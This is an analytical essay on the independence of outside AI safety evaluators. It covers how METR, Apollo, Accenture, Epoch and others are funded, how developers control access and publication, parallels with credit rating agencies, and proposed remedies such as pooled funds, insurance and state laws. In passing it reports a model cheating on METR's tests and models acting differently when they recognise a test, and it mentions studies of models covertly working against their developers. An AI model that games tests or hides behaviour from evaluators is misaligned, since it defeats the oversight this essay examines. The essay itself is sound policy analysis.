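AI evaluators are organizations outside a developer that test its models or review its safety practices. They have even fewer possible clients than the agencies that rated mortgage securities, because only a handful of developers build the most capable models. Some evaluators charge these developers, but METR, one of the most prominent, refuses their money and relies on donations. METR still depends on developers for access, because it can study an unreleased model only if the company that built it agrees.

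### Who runs and funds the tests

When developers release a major AI model, they usually publish a system card describing the model's abilities, its risks and the tests used to assess them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, traces every evaluation in 75 of these cards to its evaluator and funders. Developers ran 68 percent of the 519 evaluations themselves. Others ran the remaining evaluations, about 166 in total or roughly two per card.

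The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' model cards, and some developers fund evaluators that help assess them. Funding for outside evaluation comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would produce. These findings rely on what evaluators and funders disclose, so they would miss any payment that both sides kept private. Counting evaluations also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a months-long investigation.

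Developers do a large share of AI evaluation themselves, which weakens the bargaining position of outside evaluators. A developer can usually publish its own test results, so it can respond to a strict evaluator by hiring no outside evaluator. Mortgage issuers, by contrast, had to satisfy at least one agency because they could not give themselves a AAA rating.

### Fees, donations and free tokens

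METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems. Its donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR reports that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It takes no compensation for assessing developers, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

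According to its *Why donate?*, METR also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In an undated forum post, Elizabeth Barnes of METR described a looser policy, under which individual employees could donate if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

But METR does accept free tokens. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and developers normally charge for them. METR describes the free supply as significant and uses it for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives.

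If a limit on the share of revenue from any one developer counted only cash, every developer's share of METR's income would be zero. If the limit also counted tokens, the result could depend on how they were priced. Suppose a hypothetical evaluator receives $20 million in donations, plus tokens from two developers. If each developer's tokens are worth $1 million, each developer provides 4.5 percent of the evaluator's income. If they are worth $3 million, each provides 11.5 percent.

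The consulting firm Accenture has a much more conventional arrangement. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays it directly to evaluate them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the companies' commercial relationship extends well beyond the evaluation.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, is funded by donations and contract work. Its *Funders* lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. It gives amounts for nearly all the donations it lists, but not for the contracts, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of its revenue comes from any one developer.

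The donations Epoch receives are also concentrated. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, provided about $47.8 million, or 96 percent, of the roughly $50.1 million in donations for which Epoch gives an amount. (Epoch leaves out donations below $70,000.) That share is far above any limit on dependence discussed so far, but Epoch does not evaluate Coefficient Giving. The donor's influence would matter for evaluations only if the donor cared how particular developers performed in them.

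### From the September pledges to the December deadline

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on every frontier developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this immediately. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) reproduces the pledge, which promises "ongoing, employee-like access" and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

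On September 18, Anthropic announced an agreement with Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing the models' safeguards and trying to make the models misbehave. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. According to Stanciuc, the company said it would prefer pooled or government funding.

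A few days later OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that they include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Software companies often ask for the same when someone finds a security flaw. With an AI model, though, the delay may also let the developer describe a problem as solved by the time the public first hears of it.

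Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month, a voluntary agreement in which they promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the company's criteria for choosing evaluators. Under these criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

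These criteria are hard to apply to Anthropic's own choices. METR takes no fee, but its six employees at Anthropic use equipment and office space that Anthropic supplies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Accenture receives a fee but is large enough to do without it easily.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table shows their work at OpenAI alongside the earlier arrangements at Anthropic.

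| Evaluator | Developer | Work | Documented support from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research; reviews of its risk reports | Internal access, office space, equipment and free tokens; no fee |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Tests of models and safeguards | Direct payment and employee-like access |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Evaluation | A working relationship as an evaluator |
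| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring | Access to that run's models and records; no fee |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Access to selected models, data and researchers, plus tools and computing power |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks of work on site |
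| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside the models | A place for its researchers inside OpenAI |

Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful results. An evaluator whose entry lists only access may still receive a fee, though METR's general policy is to work without one.

Goodfire's role looks more like a contractor's. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The prospect of a sale could put more pressure on an evaluator than any fee, because its founders and investors would have much more at stake. Goodfire's refusal suggests it was not looking for a buyer, at least on those terms.

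Many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's program fell far short of its promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Altman had promised assessors the kind of access employees have, but OpenAI gave each assessor access to specific materials for a specific task. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the questions they would study, but considered the program a retreat from Altman's pledge.

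On December 3, the White House set a deadline of December 31 for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to hire outside auditors, and Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that all six had agreed to it. A few months earlier, hiring outside auditors had been a voluntary practice at a few companies. Although the six companies now had a deadline, each could still choose its auditor.

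### Control over what evaluators publish

A developer with the power to block a report can keep unfavorable findings from being published without threatening the evaluator's income. The terms of recent assessments differ considerably on whether the developer has this power.

| Assessment, 2026 | Developer's power over the report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information | METR did not change its conclusions |
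| METR on the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October | Veto and redaction | No redactions; minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic, November | Redaction of any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | May request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Two reports planned |

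In the June evaluation, METR (2026) said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company's review was only meant to protect confidential information. But because of OpenAI's legal right, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under a veto that Anthropic agreed to before its October announcement, and they expected different terms in future. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR's embedded team can now publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto.

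Anthropic still had some influence after losing the veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, but could not share most of the evidence it had found most useful. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind this estimate.

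An evaluator can be known as lenient among developers and strict among the public only if developers know more than the public about what it found. Frenkel's model of double reputation depends on this kind of gap in knowledge, and investors in mortgage securities had a similar problem.

Under the agreement quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo may not publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

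If an employee told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, and no logs confirmed it, OpenAI could keep that fact out of the report by refusing to attest to it. Apollo could still tell readers that a refusal had affected its conclusion about monitoring, though they wouldn't know whether the missing information was trivial or serious. This right is still valuable because frequent refusals would make OpenAI look bad. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as an essential part of the agreement.

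### Eleven clients, but six developers

If n developers pay an evaluator equally, each provides 1/n of its revenue. Like a rating agency, the evaluator would therefore need at least 11 paying clients to meet the American 10 percent limit. Even if all six companies covered by the White House deadline hired the same auditor and split its fees equally, each would provide 16.7 percent of its revenue. Eleven clients are enough only if they pay similar amounts. If one pays twice as much as each of the other ten, it provides 2/12 of the revenue, or 16.7 percent.

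Income from other sources can reduce each developer's share of an evaluator's total income. If k developers each pay the same fee, the evaluator's other income has to exceed (10 − k) times that fee to keep each developer's share below 10%.

| Developers paying $1 million each | Each developer's share with no other income | Other income needed to keep each below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | More than $9 million |
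| 2 | 50% | More than $8 million |
| 4 | 25% | More than $6 million |
| 6 | 16.7% | More than $4 million |
| 11 | 9.1% | None |

A small evaluator that specializes in frontier models would find this limit difficult to meet, as Kroll and Morningstar did. A large consulting firm would meet it easily. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, which neither company has said, the fees would average $200 million a year over five years. That is less than 10 percent of revenue for any firm with annual revenue above $2 billion, and Accenture's is many times that.

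A 10 percent limit would therefore favor evaluators like Accenture over specialists, although Accenture has other reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. It uses Claude Code on a large scale and helps other businesses deploy AI, so a damaging report on Claude could be awkward for its work. But Anthropic would not want to lose such a large customer, which gives Accenture some protection if it criticizes the models.

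The firm-wide figure also does not show how much individual teams depend on a client. Evaluating Anthropic may be a minor contract for Accenture but a major one for Faculty. Faculty would then resemble the local audit offices that Reynolds and Francis studied. But those offices were not lenient with their important clients, so dependence at this level does not necessarily lead to favorable treatment.

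Any measure of an evaluator's dependence on a developer should include sales of other products. Apollo Research offers Watcher, and Transluce offers Docent, which helps users analyze the behavior of AI agents. If a developer bought either product, the evaluator would have more to lose from a dispute than its assessment fee. In India, even small payments to rating agencies for other services were associated with better credit ratings.

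### Access that a developer can take back

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss some of the most serious risks. A model can do harm inside the company before its release, and the danger may depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. To study these problems, an evaluator needs internal records, early versions of models and conversations with staff. Only the developer can provide these, and it can refuse.

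Most of METR's published model evaluations have depended on two companies. Of the 15 it had listed by late September 2026, 12 were partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. METR did the other three without the developer's involvement, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone could download.

| METR's published model evaluations | Number | Share of all 15 |
|---|---|---|
| In partnership with OpenAI | 9 | 60% |
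| In partnership with Anthropic | 5 | 33% |
| Without the developer's involvement | 3 | 20% |

(The first two rows overlap because two evaluations covered models from both companies.) These counts somewhat exaggerate METR's dependence. METR can buy access to released models like any other customer, and some of its best-known research, such as an experiment on whether AI tools made programmers faster, does not require confidential information from developers.

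The inequality for leniency can describe this pressure if the client's share of revenue, s, becomes the share of an evaluator's work that relies on one developer's access, a. Leniency then helps the evaluator keep its work when

a × q > p × L

Here q is the added chance of losing access after a critical report, p is still the chance that someone exposes the leniency, and L is now the share of its work that the evaluator would lose if exposed. With a at 60 percent, p at 2 percent and L at 50 percent, leniency benefits the evaluator if criticism raises the chance of losing access by more than 1.7 percentage points. If exposure would destroy the organization, L is 100 percent and the threshold rises to 3.3 points. Only the 60 percent comes from METR's published work, and the other numbers are invented. But an evaluator that accepts no money can still have a lot to lose.

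SE Gyges argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. This weakens Amodei's comparison with banking, because a bank cannot dismiss a government supervisor for being too strict, whereas Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily. SE Gyges also considers METR's team too small. For the assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of work for one person, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

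There is reason to think q is currently low for METR. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticized the size, questions and framing of a survey Anthropic had relied on. Anthropic still let METR begin its much deeper assessment on August 12, before the September pledge. In June, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same way, and OpenAI still signed a new agreement with METR in November.

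A developer that dropped an evaluator after a public pledge would also attract attention, whereas investors usually didn't find out when a bank passed over a strict rating agency. The developer could avoid some of the publicity by letting an agreement expire or by offering a narrower subject for the next evaluation.

### Which findings on ratings apply

The research on ratings is most relevant to evaluators that accept fees. An evaluator with a few large clients would have the same incentive to favor them as the agencies that Efing and Hau studied. As with ratings, favorable results for those clients would not prove that the incentive caused them, since a developer might hire the evaluator whose methods already suited its models. Frenkel's argument may apply more strongly to AI evaluation than to the mortgage market, because there are fewer developers than there were issuers and each is likely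 to need repeated evaluations.

These studies are less informative about how an evaluator might respond to losing access to models. When an issuer left a rating agency, the agency lost both the issuer's fees and its information, so researchers could not measure the effect of losing information alone. The closest case is S&P, which gave generous ratings after it was shut out of much of the commercial mortgage market. However, S&P was trying to recover income rather than the ability to study certain models, which is what METR would want back.

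Evaluators might also treat large developers more strictly. If an evaluator approved an OpenAI safety plan that later failed badly, the mistake would be far more widely known than one at a small company. Reynolds and Francis explained the strictness of audit offices in much the same way. But auditors' mistakes can come to light quickly, while the worst outcomes that AI evaluators worry about may be very unlikely, so a lenient judgment could look correct for years.

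### Donors, former colleagues and public disagreements

Philanthropic funding can replace fees from developers, but it may leave evaluators indirectly linked to them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which had published an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work. The paper describes a network in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

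Bak-Coleman cites Page Hedley, chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight, who previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a charity whose pooled funds also support METR. He also cites Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the charities that support environmental inspectors. He uses a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after learning the details.

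This is a good argument about whether the public should be expected to trust evaluators, which is Bak-Coleman's main point. It is weaker evidence that evaluators' findings are biased. A map of connections shows a former job and a multimillion-dollar grant with the same kind of line. Former employees of AI companies may be loyal to those companies, or may have left because they disagreed with them. Evaluators also need staff who understand how developers train models, and Barnes says METR has to compete with the developers to hire such people.

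Many of these charities fund evaluators because they think advanced AI is dangerous, so they may not welcome reassuring reports. If they influenced the findings at all, they could make evaluators too alarmed about every developer. Donors with large investments in one company would be a greater concern, especially if they provided most of an evaluator's budget.

METR's disagreements with Anthropic are more direct evidence of its independence than its nonprofit status is, because a nonprofit can still fear losing access. Another example, besides the May review, is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

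Reports like these, which criticize the details but support the most important conclusion, might come from an evaluator that wanted to keep its access or from an honest one that thought the risk was low. Readers cannot tell which from the published reports alone, but the reports rule out the crudest form of favoritism, in which the evaluator repeats what the developer says.

### What a test for favoritism would need

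*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* shows who pays for evaluations, but its funding figures cannot show whether evaluators went easier on the developers they depended on most. Testing for that would require comparing several evaluators' assessments of the same model, much as Efing and Hau compared credit ratings.

Suppose evaluators A and B each score the risk of two models from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A gets a fifth of its income from the first model's developer and none from the second's. B gets no income from either developer.

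| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from A's client | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Model from another developer | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A is one point more lenient than B about its client's model, but equally strict about the other. With enough cases, a researcher could adapt the equation that Baghai and Becker used for Indian ratings:

risk score = β × developer's support for the evaluator + model + evaluator in that year

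A negative β would mean that evaluators gave lower risk scores to developers that supported them more. The researcher would need:

- at least two evaluators that answered the same question about the same model, with similar access to it;
- each developer's payments to each evaluator by year, including fees for other services and the value of free tokens;
- a record of which internal materials each evaluator could see, and when a developer granted, narrowed or withdrew access;
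- drafts or a list of changes from before the developer's review, to separate the evaluator's leniency from the developer's edits;
- later incidents, to check whether the lenient score or the strict one was closer to the truth.

Public information is far from sufficient to estimate the effect of fees on AI evaluators. Epoch's funding page, for example, names the developers Epoch has worked for, but gives no contract amounts and may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. METR receives no fees, so it would add little to such an estimate, but its agreements with different developers could help measure the effect of access.

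The four assessors at OpenAI do not provide the necessary overlap either. Apollo will look for covert misbehavior, Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests, Goodfire will examine the models' internal workings, and METR will study one training run and a monitoring system. OpenAI may learn more by giving each a separate subject, but if one is lenient, the others' reports may not reveal it. There are also few cases. Efing and Hau had 1,404 pairs of deals and agencies, whereas the ICML mapping found only about 166 evaluations that were not internal, spread across many subjects.

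An issuer almost always wants a higher rating, but it isn't obvious which result an AI developer would prefer. The developer might want a model's abilities to score high because that impresses customers, or low because dangerous abilities can require expensive safeguards.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an evaluator's results can depend on its judgment. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR published all three estimates and said none was a robust measurement. An evaluator that wanted to please a developer could have published only the estimate that suited the developer best, and a researcher would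 need to know which one that was before concluding that the evaluator had favored the developer.

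## Proposals to stop developers choosing and paying their evaluators

Developers still choose their outside evaluators, and many also pay them. Proposed remedies include rules of conduct for evaluators, a compulsory fund to hire them, and liability insurance in place of hired auditors. Several American states have also passed laws on outside evaluation. Of these measures, only the compulsory fund would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

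The table shows how each remedy would affect four ways a developer can pressure an evaluator. The Illinois law represents the state laws because it is the only one that requires regular audits.

| Remedy | Fees | Choice of evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of conduct | Developer may pay, but not for particular findings | Developer | Developer grants it and need not renew it | Evaluator has editorial control |
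| Compulsory pooled fund | Fund pays, with developers' money | Fund's administrator | Arbitrator settles disputes | Developer cannot suppress findings, but the public sees only a short statement |
| Mandatory insurance | Developer pays premiums | Developer chooses its insurer | Insurer can make it a condition of cover | Insurer has little reason to publish |
| Illinois audit law | Developer pays | Developer | Law requires it | Developer publishes a redacted report |

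### Rules of conduct

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from September 18, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluators. They want every frontier developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company, on conditions that include these:

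- The developer does not own or govern the evaluator, and the two have no other significant business with each other.
- No payment or other reward depends on what the evaluator finds.
- The evaluator has full editorial control. The developer can redact information only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.
- The evaluator gets the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.
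- The developer does not retaliate over unflattering findings, and the evaluator can count on funding if it does.

The first condition would probably exclude Accenture, because it is also a large customer of Anthropic.

The ban on paying for particular findings would achieve less. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million from a developer this year and hopes for a four-year renewal worth $8 million. Under the ban, a critical report cannot cost the evaluator this year's fee. But if the report makes renewal 25 percentage points less likely, the evaluator loses $2 million on average, as much as the fee the ban protects. Secure funding would cover this loss, but the signatories do not say who should provide it.

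The letter gives the Forum's own standard, AEF-1, as an example of suitable terms. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were among its first users. The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist on the evaluator's independence. After Bak-Coleman criticized the Forum's links to the AI industry in his first essay, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. He was not persuaded, and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes several gaps in the standard.

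The AEF-1 checklist covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not those who left recently or are negotiating a job. An evaluator who took part in METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic was discussing a job there, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. The journal PNAS, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. METR did disclose the job talks to readers, in the list that Bak-Coleman used as a source. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts of interest, which is broader than its individual questions.

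AEF-1 also does not expressly prohibit a developer's rival from controlling the evaluator, although it bars the developer itself from doing so. A rival's control could make the evaluator too harsh. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it but could continue the work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

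The Forum could close both gaps with a few extra questions. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to answer. He imagines an evaluator who worries that anything less than a glowing report will mean no invitation to return, and argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this. Disclosure does not help much, because every evaluator that hopes to return has the same conflict. The open letter opposes retaliation, but the protections it specifies concern lawsuits and funding, so they do not cover a developer that lets an agreement expire. A contract that guaranteed access for several years would help, though the pressure would return as the contract neared its end.

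### A fund that hires the evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed that leading developers pay 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund. Each was then spending $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. It would rotate assessors after a set period so that none became too close to one company. But contributions would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked its assessments could stop paying.

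Independent verification organizations are private bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) fear that these bodies will repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies if developers can shop around for a lenient one. They propose an oversight body to decide which organizations qualify, and a separately governed administrator to collect compulsory payments and assign the work. Neither developers nor evaluators would have a role in governing the administrator.

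The following example uses an invented developer, Alder, and invented amounts.

1. **Collection.** The law requires six developers to pay in advance. Alder pays $10 million toward a fund of $60 million, based on how many models it has, how often they change and how complex they are to assess. The administrator keeps part of the fund in reserve for repeat tests and incidents. Neither the developers nor the original evaluators can veto the use of the reserve.
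2. **Assignment.** The administrator invites bids to test whether Alder's new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Three evaluators submit plans that set out their methods and the evidence they need. A committee rejects one plan because the evaluator's security is weak. It finds the other two equally good and chooses between them by rotation. Alder can object if the evaluator has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it cannot choose a replacement.
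3. **Access.** The evaluator asks for monitoring logs, and Alder offers a summary instead. An arbitration authority makes a binding decision. If the evaluator still cannot get the evidence, it can report that there was not enough to reach a conclusion, so Alder cannot earn a pass by withholding the logs.
4. **Payment.** The administrator pays the evaluator in stages, for example after data collection, delivery of the evidence and submission of the final assessment. The evaluator earns the same whether Alder passes or fails, and gets no bonus for finding more problems.
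5. **Review.** Alder can correct the problems and have the evaluator test the model again, or dispute the findings before a panel of other evaluators. The oversight body later checks a sample of evaluations, some chosen at random and others because the stakes were high or someone complained. An evaluator with unsupported conclusions must redo the analysis at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures stop new assignments and can cost it its license.

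The fund mainly reduces q in the inequality for leniency, s × q > p × L, where q is the added chance of losing work after a critical report. It does so because Alder cannot dismiss the evaluator or keep it from getting the next assignment. The arbitration authority does the same for access, which the rules of conduct could not do.

Kalkar and colleagues propose barring evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess, but some pressure would remain because an individual evaluator might still hope for a job at Alder. They note that there are few qualified evaluators and that many move in the same circles as developers' staff.

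### The industry as sole payer

In the example, each of the six developers supplies 16.7 percent of the money that evaluators receive from the fund. This exceeds the 10 percent limit for American rating agencies, but a single developer has little power over evaluators because it cannot withhold its share. The developers could still act together to persuade the government to cut fees. A cut of a quarter would take $15 million a year from evaluators and the bodies that support them, so every evaluator would have reason to avoid alarming the industry as a whole.

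To limit this risk, Kalkar and colleagues want a public body to approve the fund's budget and fees, as the SEC does for the board that oversees American company auditors. They also suggest that companies that use AI should eventually contribute. Those companies might welcome strict evaluations, because they suffer if a model they have bought fails. If they paid half of the $60 million, each developer's share would fall to 8.3 percent, and developers would no longer provide all the money.

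The precedents that Kalkar and colleagues cite support parts of the plan, but none combines compulsory pooled payments with the assignment of private evaluators. The American audit board collects compulsory fees from companies, but the companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Drug companies pay fees that help fund reviews of new medicines at the Food and Drug Administration, but government employees make the decisions. British financial regulators can appoint an outside expert to review a firm at the firm's expense, but there is no shared fund. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board that hears appeals of its moderation decisions, but the board still depends on Meta for more money. The Franken amendment's plan to assign rating agencies to deals is closer to the proposed fund, but it never took effect.

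This process may be too slow. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading developers and say an evaluation should apply only to the version tested. Bidding, objections and arbitration could easily take longer than two months. The administrator could assign each developer an evaluator in advance for a year or two, but the evaluator and developer would then have more time to become close.

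Evaluators might also publish less than they do now. The developer and the oversight body would get the full report, while the public would get a statement of the result, its scope and its limitations, along with anonymous findings from many evaluations. METR's recent reports on Anthropic and OpenAI contain much more detail, even after redactions. Outsiders would have to rely on the oversight body to notice a lenient evaluation.

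The quality checks have a similar limit. Reviewers can establish whether an evaluator followed its plan and supported its conclusions, but not whether a reassuring judgment about a rare disaster was correct, so they would be checking for carelessness more than for leniency. Much would depend on how well the new bodies worked, and most of them do not exist yet.

### Insurance in place of hired auditors

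*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that AI developers should have to buy liability insurance, which pays other people for harm the developer causes. The insurer would assess the developer's risks before setting a price, and would lose its own money if it underestimated them.

Suppose a policy covers damage up to $1 billion, and the true chance of a claim for the full amount is 2 percent a year. The average cost to the insurer is $20 million a year. If a lenient assessment puts the chance at 1 percent and the insurer charges $10 million, it loses $10 million a year on average. (This leaves out administrative costs and profit.)

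If an accident happens, an insurer that underestimated the risk has to pay the claim whether or not anyone discovers why its estimate was wrong. A hired evaluator that made the same mistake would suffer only if someone traced the accident to its lenient assessment.

Insurers may also have a reason to invest in safety for the whole industry. LawAI gives the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbors, and although its owner gains nothing from their safety, an insurer that covers the whole street pays fewer claims. Similarly, an insurer that covered several frontier developers might pay for research that made all their models safer.

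However, insurers would have the same few clients as evaluators do. A specialist that insured only frontier developers might depend heavily on each of them, and a developer could move to a competitor with a lower price or easier conditions. The problem would be smaller for a large general insurer. If an insurer collected $20 billion in premiums, six developers paying $20 million each would account for 0.6 percent of that.

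Rare claims also make it harder to tell whether the price is too low. If each of the six developers independently has a 2 percent chance of a major claim each year, the chance of any claim in a given year is only 11 percent, and the chance of ten years without one is 30 percent. An insurer that charged half the right price could report profits throughout those ten years and take clients from more careful competitors. Insurers in other industries have sometimes underpriced risk to win business, or accepted box-checking in place of real precautions.

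An insurer also has less reason to worry about damage above the policy's limit. If the policy covered only $1 billion, a $50 billion disaster would cost the insurer no more than a $1 billion accident. Insurance is therefore better suited to serious but limited accidents than to the catastrophes that concern many AI evaluators.

Some insurers do not want the business. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Mosaic said the technology was too much of a "black box". Insurers also cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. That is the main obstacle to insuring companies that use AI, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*,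 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature.

Insurers may need outside evaluators. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that frontier AI is difficult to insure today because insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risk. If an insurer hired the evaluator, the developer would no longer choose the evaluator or control its fee. The evaluator would then have to please the insurer, which would want to know the true risk before agreeing to cover it. However, the evaluator would be independent only if the insurer could afford to lose the developer as a customer.

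### What the laws say about choice and payment

Three states passed laws on independent evaluation of AI in 2026, and members of Congress introduced a federal bill. None of these measures limits how much of an evaluator's revenue may come from one developer.

| Law or bill | Is evaluation compulsory? | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Limit on revenue from one developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
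| California SB 813 | No | The company, if it wants an evaluation | The company may pay, at market rates | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Developer | Developer | None |
| Connecticut SB 5 | No | State approves up to five organizations, and companies decide whether to take part | Not specified | None specified |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes, with reports at least every six months | Developer, from a list of licensed organizations | Developer, by implication | None, but regulators could add one |

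California's governor signed SB 813 on September 9. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which requires a state agency to develop criteria for designating independent verification organizations by January 2028. These organizations may accept payment from the companies they assess, but not on terms that depend on the result, and they must not depend on those companies for operations or management. The law does not mention dependence on a company for revenue, although the agency must consider whether financial relationships affect an organization's judgment. The listed criteria are a minimum, so the agency could add a limit on such dependence.

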